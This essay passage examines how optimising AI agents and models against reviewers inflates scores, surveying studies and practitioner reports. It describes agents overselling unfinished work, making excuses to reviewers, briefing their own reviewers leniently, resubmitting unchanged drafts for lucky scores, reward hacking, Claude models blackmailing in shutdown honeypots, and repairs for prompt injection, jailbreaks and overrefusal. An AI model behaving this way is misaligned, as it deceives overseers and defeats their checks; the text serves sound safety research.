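The gap also doesn't show that optimisation inflated the test scores, because test results and maintainers' judgements could differ even without optimisation. If developers' efforts to raise benchmark scores were the cause, we would expect the gap to grow with newer models. The evidence that it grew is weak. Test scores rose faster than maintainers' scores by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

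The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a maintainer comments. With feedback or better instructions, the agents could probably have fixed many of the style problems.

### Research judged by the authors of the original studies

Kirgis and colleagues chose reviewers who already knew the research questions in depth. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data differ from its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language model use, and further computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference.

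On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, unsupported conclusions, and dense writing. In one case, the agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals and, when these failed, concluded that no such method could work. The reviewers were more impressed by the agents' literature reviews and engineering, and found the agents' early hypotheses similar to the original authors' first ideas.

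The agents had already had their drafts reviewed several times by AI. One reviewer was a subagent, a separate instance of the model that could see only the finished paper and a conference review form. The agents also had access to three outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink, but only one of the two agents used refine.ink.

The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, so the experts did not overturn a favourable verdict from it. It usually gave a "weak reject", which was somewhat more lenient than the experts' scores. The Stanford tool was more lenient than the subagent and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave these recommendations too much weight and cited them in their final reports.

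The AI reviews listed many of the faults the experts found, but mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to get a better review. Greenblatt, by contrast, has reported agents overselling their work.

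The rejections are therefore poor evidence of score inflation. The agents never got a high score from their main internal reviewer, so the experts had none to contradict. The study also can't show how well the AI reviewers recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

The experts reviewed only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced the study's design or interpretation. They saw similar failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

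### When a human verdict can stand for true quality

The reviewers in these studies had very different amounts of time and knowledge. Kirchner's contractors had 45 seconds per solution, while the experts who reviewed the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions. Calling all their verdicts "human judgement" hides differences that could change the result.

In the reading experiment, three to five human annotators had settled each answer with no time limit, and Wen and colleagues used these answers to measure the mistakes of evaluators who had three minutes. This is reasonable when anyone can find the answer by reading a passage carefully. It would be less reasonable for questions that require specialist knowledge, because several untrained people might agree on the same wrong answer.

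None of these studies compared people with different amounts of time or expertise on the same optimised work, so we can't tell how much a longer time limit would have reduced the 65% false-positive rate. More time would probably help an evaluator find an invented quotation, because they can check it against the passage, but it may not help someone who doesn't know what a good experiment looks like. If no available expert can assess an argument, neither more time nor more training will be enough.

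Experts can also disagree with one another, or with their own earlier standards. The maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes their projects had once accepted. On average, though, they judged those fixes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the disagreements were probably about minor changes. Dividing by 68% allows for such disagreements, but not for errors that all the maintainers share. If maintainers tend to miss a certain kind of bug that is more common in AI-written code, the adjusted scores will still be too high.

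An expert is therefore most useful as a gold evaluator when there is independent evidence that they can detect the relevant errors. Their verdicts must also not be used in the optimisation.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest running experiments on tasks that experts can judge reliably but non-experts can't. Researchers could then use the experts' verdicts as the reference to measure how much a kind of help, such as a debate between two models, improves the non-experts' judgement. Such an experiment could also vary the non-experts' time and compare their verdicts on work from before and after optimisation, which would show whether longer reviews catch the errors that training has made harder to see.

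## Agents that are reviewed while they work

An expert's verdicts can serve as a measure of true quality only if nobody has used them to shape the work. On a long project, agents may use reviews to shape almost everything. An agent, or a group of agents, works for hours or days, calls a reviewer at intervals and uses the findings to decide what to do next. A reviewer used this way is called an in-loop reviewer. The model's weights stay the same, so any inflation must build up in the project's code, data, notes and write-up.

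### Where selection enters the loop

Suppose the housing association now wants software that predicts heating costs for each of its flats. A planning agent splits the job into tasks and hands them to worker agents. After each stage, another copy of the model reviews the results.

When several workers have attempted the same task in parallel, the reviewer picks the version the project continues from. It also lists faults, which the workers repair, but any faults it missed remain. A worker may respond to a complaint by changing only the description of the work, for example by listing a missing test as a limitation instead of running it. The planner uses the latest review to decide whether the project is finished. The reviewer's instructions affect all of this, and an agent on the project may have written them.

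An agent can clear the faults found in a review without improving the project. Willison (2026) quotes a developer whose team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. The model switched off the insecure features, and the product stopped working. A second security review might well have passed the broken product.

Choosing at every stage also selects much more strongly than choosing once at the end. Suppose the project has ten stages and four workers. The association could let each worker finish a separate project and keep the best, or it could keep the best version after each stage and have all four workers continue from there. Both plans take the same amount of work. We assume that each worker's contribution to a stage adds some quality and error to the score, both independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that an outside reviewer shares half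 of the error variance.

| When the in-loop reviewer chooses | Rise in its score | Rise in quality | Inflation in its score | Inflation in an outside reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, among four finished projects | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| After each of the ten stages | 14.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 3.6 |

Choosing at every stage multiplies each number by √10, or about 3.2. The association gets much better software, but an outside reviewer also overrates it by about three times as much. This assumes that the errors stay in the work after a version is chosen, as a misleading chart would. If the reviewer was just generous that day, a fresh reading would remove that overrating.

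### Greenblatt's experience with AI reviewers

Ryan Greenblatt described projects of this kind in April 2026 in the Redwood Research post that proposed the idea of apparent-success-seeking. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often in a system where a planner starts worker agents and the project runs without human help. Many of his tasks were very difficult and hard to check with a program. A separate AI reviewer, told to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions, gave him a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work. On harder work, he repeatedly ran into four problems.

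Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes wrote instructions that led to much less critical reviews. Greenblatt tentatively thinks that the agents had learned a general tendency to play down problems, and that this tendency also affected how they briefed reviewers.

Agents also wrote accounts of their work that convinced reviewers they had succeeded when they hadn't. Occasionally this worked even on a reviewer told to look for that exact type of cheating. When a reviewer pointed out that part of a task was missing, the agent might say it had run out of time, although it had no deadline, or call the gap a documented limitation. AI reviewers often accepted such excuses. The agents were much more responsive when a human user merely hinted that something needed doing.

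A third problem was that a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but were rated higher. For example, if honest runs make 60 units of progress and the reviewer rates them at 60, while cheating runs make 30 and are rated at 80, keeping the highest-rated run favours cheating runs.

Finally, reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless their instructions told them to look for it and described the type. In one project, several runs tried to raise the same number, and Greenblatt asked a model to merge their approaches and explain how they differed. One approach was blatant cheating. The model's summary didn't make this clear, and he wasted time having the model tune the combined version. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it.

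He attributes these problems to both gullible reviewers and workers that exaggerate. He also found that cheating became more common as he applied more agent labour to a task, for instance by running several attempts and keeping the best. Large tasks may encourage cheating for other reasons. Selection alone could also produce this pattern. If 5% of runs cheat and a cheating run always looks best, keeping the best of ten runs selects a cheating run 40% of the time.

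Reviewers can also raise too many issues. A commenter on the Redwood Research post has two AI models review his papers and a third revise them, and he says the loop seems endless. By his account, the reviewers find new issues in every round, never report everything they find, and raise some points that aren't problems. An agent that keeps revising until a review raises no issues may therefore never finish, or may finish only after it has learned which excuses the reviewer accepts.

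### Projects steered by their own reviews

Near the end of the post, Greenblatt observes that outside reviewers seemed somewhat worse at judging the quality of such a project when the system doing the work had periodically run its own reviews to assess quality and choose what to do next. He presumes that optimising against one type of review makes that review less reliable, and that the effect carries over to a somewhat different type. The system's own reviewer serves as a training reviewer here, so Greenblatt's presumption implies that it shares errors with the outside reviewer.

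This is one practitioner's experience, without measurements. Greenblatt does not say how many projects were involved or compare reviewers' scores with a measure of true quality. His wording also does not make clear whether the reviewers rated these projects too highly or had more trouble telling good projects from bad ones, both of which the two-reviewer model predicts.

Greenblatt's way of working may also make these problems more likely. In another comment on the post, an employee of an AI company says that Greenblatt seems to give models very difficult tasks in systems that rely heavily on self-critique, and that this produces the behaviour more reliably than most uses the employee has seen. Greenblatt expects the problems to be much rarer when a person works closely with the agent on ordinary programming.

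Several other explanations are possible. People are more likely to set up periodic reviews for long and difficult projects, which reviewers may judge less accurately whether or not the work was reviewed along the way. Projects with periodic reviews also contain old reviews, replies to them and notes on fixed faults, which could persuade a later reviewer even if the earlier reviews had not influenced the work. Finally, if the reviews remove the worst faults, the finished projects differ less in quality, which lowers the correlation between score and quality even without any shared error.

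An experiment could separate these explanations. It would need a set of hard tasks for which hidden tests or experts can establish true quality. The agent would attempt each task under three conditions, with the same computing budget:

- Nobody reviews the project until the end.
- A reviewer reads the work at intervals and leaves its reviews in the project's files, but a random draw decides which version continues and the workers never see the comments.
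- The reviewer's findings steer the project.

Outside reviewers would then score the finished projects without knowing which condition each came from. Half the reviewers would see the agent's own write-up, and the other half would see a plain summary by someone who also doesn't know the condition.

| Explanation | Result we would expect |
|---|---|
| Harder or longer tasks | No difference between conditions, since every task appears in all three |
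| Material left behind by the reviews | Outside reviewers do just as badly when the reviews had no influence on the work |
| Persuasive write-ups | The difference disappears when reviewers see only the plain summary |
| Narrower range of quality | Reviewers rank the steered projects less well, but do not overrate them compared with other projects of equal quality |
| Shared error | Reviewers overrate steered projects compared with others of equal quality, and those who share more errors with the in-loop reviewer do so more |

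One possible explanation is that steering makes the agent's write-ups more persuasive. Reviewers who saw those write-ups would then rate steered projects above unsteered ones of equal quality, but other reviewers would not.

### Essays revised in conversation with a judge

A smaller experiment on essays did compare a judge inside the loop with one outside it. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and gave written advice, and the author revised the essay. Human annotators with humanities backgrounds scored the essays using the same rubric. Three of them marked each version, and none saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

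When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, the judge rated the revised versions much higher than human annotators did, although their scores for the originals had been roughly the same. In the last round, the annotators' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both recorded continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap between the judge's and annotators' scores was smaller, and the annotators' scores rose in the later rounds.

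Pan and colleagues also showed each version to an offline judge, which was the same model as the in-loop judge but without the earlier conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones. Little of the inflation carried over, even though we might expect two judges with the same weights to share nearly all their errors. This counts against a general version of Greenblatt's presumption.

The judge's mistake seems to have depended on how much of the conversation it and the author could see. Pan and colleagues varied the number of earlier rounds visible to each. The judge's scores diverged from human scores when the author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and diverged further when both saw three instead of one. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant.

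They suggest that the author and judge rely on the same false signs of quality because both are the same model. That alone would not explain why the offline judge did better. Another possibility, which the study did not test, is that a judge that sees its own advice in the conversation scores the essay higher for following it, while a judge that sees only the essay cannot.

A new reviewer given an empty context does not see the earlier conversation about an agent's project, but the agent may have left much of the same history in its notes, write-up and replies to reviewers. The offline judge in the experiment saw only a single essay. This difference could reconcile the experiment with Greenblatt's observation. So could the difference in length, since five revisions of an essay allow far less selection than days of autonomous work.

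### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Some systems use reviews to improve an agent's instructions instead of one piece of work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such systems for contract review, legal compliance and code quality assessment. In the main design, one model diagnoses the agent's failures, another drafts a change to its instructions, and a reviewer called the Teacher approves or rejects the draft. A coordinating agent then applies the approved change and tests the result.

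One of the judges in these systems checked whether the agent's explanations matched those of human experts, and it favoured certain keywords. The model that drafted changes to the agent made it begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not become more precise at finding defects.

A judge's false complaint can make an agent worse if the system changes the agent in response. In one case, a software error caused the reference labels to mark a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly objected to the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the objection as a mistake. The system then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which made the agent worse at later cases too. If the judge had only been grading the agent,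 it would have got just this one case wrong.

The Teacher read the text of each proposed change but could not see how the agent would behave with it. Over roughly fifty rounds of changes, six that the Teacher had approved lowered the agent's measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the system reversed them. After a rejection, the model drafting the change could revise it up to three times, with access to the earlier objections. Wahi points out that a draft accepted on the last attempt may be a better change, or may only be more likely to get the Teacher's approval.

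Wahi also tried to improve a judge by having a model rewrite its instructions. The judge rated software on a five-point scale. Its scores exactly matched those of human engineers 80% of the time on a small tuning set, but matched the reference labels only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code directories.

Part of this fall may come from a change in the labels. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model adjusted to match those engineers had scored the other 39. The judge matched the scores for 28 of the 54. Wahi mostly gives the size of the tuning set as 15, but once as ten. If it was the 15 directories that engineers scored, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39 (41%). Overfitting to the tuning set and disagreement with the other model could both have contributed, but these figures don't separate their effects. The misses were small on average,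 at a little over one point.

The clearest success came from the largest test suite, which had 100 contract cases. A round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used to guide the changes and by 10.5 points on the other 19. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement applied to new cases. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and repeating an unchanged test could change the result by one case. The same kind of AI judge scored both groups, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether the gain would hold with a different reviewer.

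All of Wahi's systems used one family of models, most test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. Outsiders can't repeat the work because the software is private. The report therefore shows that these failures happen in practice, but gives little idea of how often.

### Groups of agents competing for a score

The loop can also be a leaderboard. In three automated research projects in 2026, groups of four to six Claude agents submitted results, an evaluation scored each submission, and the agents could read one another's work. Most runs lasted about 16 hours. At intervals, the researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to do and whether it would act differently without competition.

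One project aimed to teach a model invented concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But questions to the copies revealed that one agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public test as uninformative and was working directly on the score that was meant to be held out. A third had submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row to benefit from random variation in that score, which was therefore no longer held out.

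In another project, agents submitted drafts of a blog post to AI judges for scoring. The post had to argue for a conclusion that the researchers had set in advance. The agents soon noticed that the same text could score 3.0 on one reading and 5.75 on another, and they began to resubmit unchanged drafts. After about 150 submissions, the content of the post had barely changed. The researchers asked for new approaches, altered the weights in the score and supplied a draft of their own, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. Their original instructions had told them to maximise the score, and they put this ahead of the later requests.

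This is the same regressional mechanism as with the model variants on Chatbot Arena, but here the agents kept the luckiest of several scores for one unchanged text. A new review would remove this inflation, but not inflation from persuasive wording. An outside reviewer's score for such a project therefore depends on which kind of error the agents found.

In the most successful of the three projects, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Their first attempts already earned top marks, which made the score useless. They then devised harder tests of their own and found a method that worked. The researchers think the agents were free to pursue the real aim because they could no longer raise the score. The task was also easier to check than a blog post, which may explain as much of the success.

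When the researchers repeated the backdoor and blog-post projects, the agents behaved similarly, even though the second blog-post run used a different Claude model. But the researchers studied only three projects, chosen as illustrations, and they suspect that asking for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged the agents to cheat on the blog post.

The human reviewers also had trouble, because each run produced a lot of dense, jargon-filled text and people tended to find what they expected. The researcher who thought the first project had gone well had missed the cheating. In the repeat of the blog-post project, the researcher had written off the whole run and missed some real work. For example, one agent had stopped resubmitting drafts and gathered new data from an online forum.

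### Whether newer models oversell their work less

Greenblatt wrote about models that Anthropic has since replaced. In April 2026, he estimated about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. These forecasts were for tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks had been for the old ones. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

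Early reports were encouraging. Claude Opus 4.7 came out a few days after the Redwood Research post, and one user commented there that it was less prone to stopping with a task only partly done. In May, MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.8 With Gains in Coding and Honesty* (2026) quoted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Greenblatt had made a similar complaint, that he had almost never seen a model volunteer doubts about its work.

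Later reports are more mixed. In July, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour.

These figures come from the company that makes the models. The evaluators in the Opus 4.8 assessment were mostly from the same family as the model under test, so they may share some of its errors. If a model has become better at making unfinished work look complete, they could undercount its false claims.

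Greenblatt also warns that comparisons over time can mislead, because in his experience models oversell most often on tasks near the limit of what they can do. A newer model may find last year's test tasks easy and make few mistakes that it could leave out of its account, even if it oversells as often as the old one did on tasks that are hard enough. A fair comparison would give each model tasks near its own limit and count the known faults missing from its account of the work.

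## Whether a fix made for one review holds under another

A developer who finds that an agent leaves known faults out of its reports will usually retrain the agent or change its instructions, repeat the review, and stop when the complaint no longer appears. This also optimises the agent against a review, although the aim is to correct the agent's reporting.

Suppose the housing association's AI judge objects that the agent presents uncertain running costs as certain. After the agent is retrained, the judge hardly ever makes this complaint. When the heating engineer reads some new reports, she might find that the agent now gives a range wherever the evidence is weak. She might instead find ranges in the summary, which the judge reads closely, but none in the tables. Or she might find that the agent hedges every figure, even those from the association's own gas bills, so the reports no longer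 help anyone decide.

| Outcome | The fault, as the first reviewer measures it | The same fault in other settings | Other faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is gone | Falls | Falls | No change |
| It is gone only where the first reviewer looks | Falls | Little or no change | No change |
| Another fault has replaced it | Falls | Falls | Rise |

The first reviewer's results are the same in all three rows, so to tell the rows apart, the developer needs a second measure of the original fault, in settings unlike those used for the repair, and a measure of what the repair might have damaged. The new fault can also be another way of fooling the same judge. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, the policy switched to another.

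### Ten faults repaired by AI agents

Chen, Wen and Kirchner took all three kinds of measurement in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores and code before trying again. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data or text from a stronger model.

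For each fault, the agents optimised three to five sets of benchmark questions. The score on each set is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which discourages methods that work on only one benchmark. Shares of 60%, 60% and 10% give 33%, whereas an ordinary average would give 43%. If any one set shows no improvement, the overall score is zero.

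| Fault | Gap closed on the optimised benchmarks | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking) | 96% | Choices between points and ethics in text adventures |
| Stating what the model knows to be false, under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) | 67% | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
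| Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Revealing personal information | 57% | Questions under a different regulation |
| Seeking power without need | 41% | Games left out of the optimisation |
| Making claims that a source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | Conversations built on a false premise |

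The agents never saw the held-out questions. Chen and colleagues required each held-out test to involve the same cause of the fault in a different setting, so a fix for lying under pressure did not also have to stop a model from lying when told to.

For all ten faults, the method with the highest optimised score also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best held-out result and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where it still helped. Because they had used the held-out test to choose the method, they checked the choice with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods improved the audit results for almost every fault.

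### How much of the gain remained

For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower scores are better.

| Position on the optimised benchmarks | Audit score for deception | Audit score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Near the top (the chosen method) | 5.7 | 2.1 |

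If we take an audit score of 1 as perfect, the same formula gives a rough estimate of how much carried over. For prompt injection, the chosen method closed about 86% of the gap in the audits, similar to the 79% on the optimised benchmarks. For deception, it closed only about 28% in the audits, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. Part of that difference may come from the audits being stricter, since one bad answer determines the rating of a whole conversation.

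The methods near the middle of the ranking had already achieved nearly all of the improvement in the audits. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have had nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or that small models trained for half an hour may have reached their limit. Gains may instead have been shrinking gradually without stopping. Four methods for each of two faults are too few to tell which explanation is right. For deception, the method near the bottom of the ranking raised the benchmark score slightly but made the audited behaviour worse than it was without training.

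The audits may also share some errors with the rest of the study, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge and another Claude model designed the repairs. No people checked whether the repaired models seemed more honest.

### Repairs made for a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether optimising several benchmarks at once mattered by giving one team a single prompt injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Two other benchmarks had been optimised in the main runs but not by this team. The method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). However, it closed 69.4% on the tool-using test that the main runs had held out.

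A developer who had run only that held-out test would have concluded that the fault was gone, whereas the other two alone would have suggested that the fix worked nowhere else. A single held-out result can therefore mislead in either direction, depending on how closely the held-out test resembles the one the fix was made for.

Jailbreaks gave a more consistent result. Each of three eight-agent teams optimised for a different benchmark, and the team's winner was then tested on three benchmarks it had not seen. The average change on those unseen benchmarks was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, although the typical agent had closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark. This matches the second row of the table of outcomes, in which the fault disappears only in what the first reviewer checks.

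### Models that refuse too much

The simplest way to stop a model from helping with harmful requests is to make it refuse more requests of every kind. In the jailbreak runs, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

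Two larger runs show the same trade-off. Twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on one with 72 billion. Both groups tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, scored by Petri audits. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0. The rejected method did better on nine of the ten kinds of behaviour, but it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model and contributed to 84 of the 90 on the larger one.

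When agents seek the highest score that a limit permits, such as one on refusals, the winner tends to end up very close to the limit, and sometimes over it. On the smaller model, the winner's refusal rating was 1.047, slightly above the limit of 1.024. It passed because the rule allowed for measurement error, and the bottom of its confidence interval was exactly at the limit.

The ten smaller repairs may also have weakened the models in other ways. Chen and colleagues tested mathematics, general knowledge and the ability to follow precise instructions, but their tests could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is less likely that all ten were. If rises and falls were equally likely and the repairs were independent,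 all ten scores would fall only once in 1,024 tries. However, some of the repairs shared a starting model, so they were not fully independent.

### Human ideas and attempts to cheat

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed 30 repairs for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human proposal on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

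The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents had roughly 150 attempts. Some of the agents' lead must therefore come from picking the luckiest of many noisy results, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also uses the benchmarks that the agents had optimised for, and it would be fairer to score both sets of methods on the held-out tests. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

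A monitor searched 1,601 runs for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. Opus confirmed cheating in 39 runs (2.4%), and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. Ten used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent misled the reviewer that approved proposals (some runs did more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

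The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the same model did the research and confirmed the cheating. If it tends to accept a certain excuse, it may have accepted it both when doing the research and when checking it.

### Training close to the test

Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Tests like this, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave, are called honeypots. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to fix the behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three honeypots, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

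| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows differ on a broader automated assessment covering many other situations, although their results in the table are equally good. Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on the broader assessment. The model trained to give advice did best, even though it was never trained on situations where it faced the temptation itself.

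Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models. Those models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues think training close to a test is risky because it makes the remaining problems harder to detect. They still think it makes sense for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one jailbreak, where the test covers most of what the developer wants to fix.

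Using dissimilar data was not enough by itself. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it to match its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Explanations also helped in the similar scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues infer that a model generalises better when it learns why an action is right as well as which action to take.

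### When dissimilar training does not carry over

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. With a large enough set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. A related method was less successful in an experiment at another company.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose good actions, another on documents in which AIs choose bad actions, and the third on neither. They then gave all three the same reasoning training.

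On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copy given good documents did best and the copy given bad ones did worst, as expected. On a varied set of chat tests, these two copies did about equally well, and neither did worse than the copy given no documents. The average scores of all three did not differ significantly on tests of agents, which included programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating.

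If the models were learning to copy what they read, it is hard to explain why the bad documents helped. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made the topic more noticeable to the models. It did not rule out that the models became better at recognising a test, in which case a higher score would not mean better behaviour in ordinary use.

The two companies used different documents, and OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. That could matter, because earlier training can change what a model learns from later examples. In another 2026 experiment, Anthropic trained models on different specifications of their values, then trained them all on identical conversations about cheese preferences. Each model extended the values in its own specification to unrelated subjects such as art and transport. Models prepared this way also behaved better in complex agentic tests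 after training on simple conversations.

### Repairs by prompting

Developers can also try to correct an agent without retraining it. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes his attempts to stop Claude Opus 4.5 from abandoning large tasks early and reporting them as complete.

He first told the agent to work thoroughly, but it often ignored the instruction. He then added a checklist for it to follow before finishing, with a separate AI reviewer, but the agent made excuses to the reviewer. Next he changed the software to prevent the agent from stopping until it had written a sentence confirming that it had completed the checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence without completing the checklist. He fixed these problems one at a time, for example by making the agent restart the checklist after every correction.

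The final arrangement mostly worked. It reduced the original fault but partly replaced it with a milder one, slowing the agent down and adding unnecessary material to its work. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made performance worse overall because the agent spent too long on the checks.

Greenblatt estimates that tailored measures like these resolved about 80% of one aspect of the misbehaviour and about 50% of a related one. He does not name the two aspects or describe how he measured them, so the figures are impressions. He says the measures depended on his own judgement and that a general-purpose version would have worked less well. He also expects any such measure to become less useful once a system optimises against it, as he thought had happened with reviewers inside long projects.

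### What developers' own measures show

Greenblatt argues more broadly that AI companies improve their models on the limited measures of alignment they have, and then report those same measures. He expects misbehaviour on the hardest tasks to get worse by default as models become more capable. Whether it lessens then depends on how far the gains on the companies' measures carry over to those tasks.

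Anthropic's account is more favourable. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety and capabilities document published with the model, calls it "on essentially every dimension we can measure, the best-aligned model" Anthropic had released. Greenblatt accepts that this may be true, because earlier models may have been much worse. He thinks blatant reward hacking, in particular, was probably much worse in them. He also considers employees' general impressions of a model harder to overfit than a test score. But he notes that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when told not to, much like earlier models, even though he presumes Anthropic was trying to reduce this.

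The work by Kutasov and colleagues answers part of Greenblatt's criticism. They tested their repairs on situations unlike the training data, and among released models only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had trained on the scenarios close to the honeypots. But Greenblatt's complaints concern Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which did well in Anthropic's assessments. An assessment without long, hard-to-check tasks like his could miss their faults even if nobody had optimised the models for it.

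### Whether to train on a measure of alignment at all

If a repair can hide a fault from the test that found it, a developer might use that test only for checking. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) argues for this with an example. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, each with a 10% chance of working, and a test that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

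Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. If the developer trains one model at a time and discards those that fail, the first one to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to do so, nearly all the models pass, and one that passes has about a 10% chance of being aligned.

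The post acknowledges that real developers use earlier results to choose what to try next and look for the highest score, rather than just discarding failures at random. Chen and colleagues' agents did the same. Searching this way optimises somewhat against the test, though the post expects it to do much less damage than direct training.

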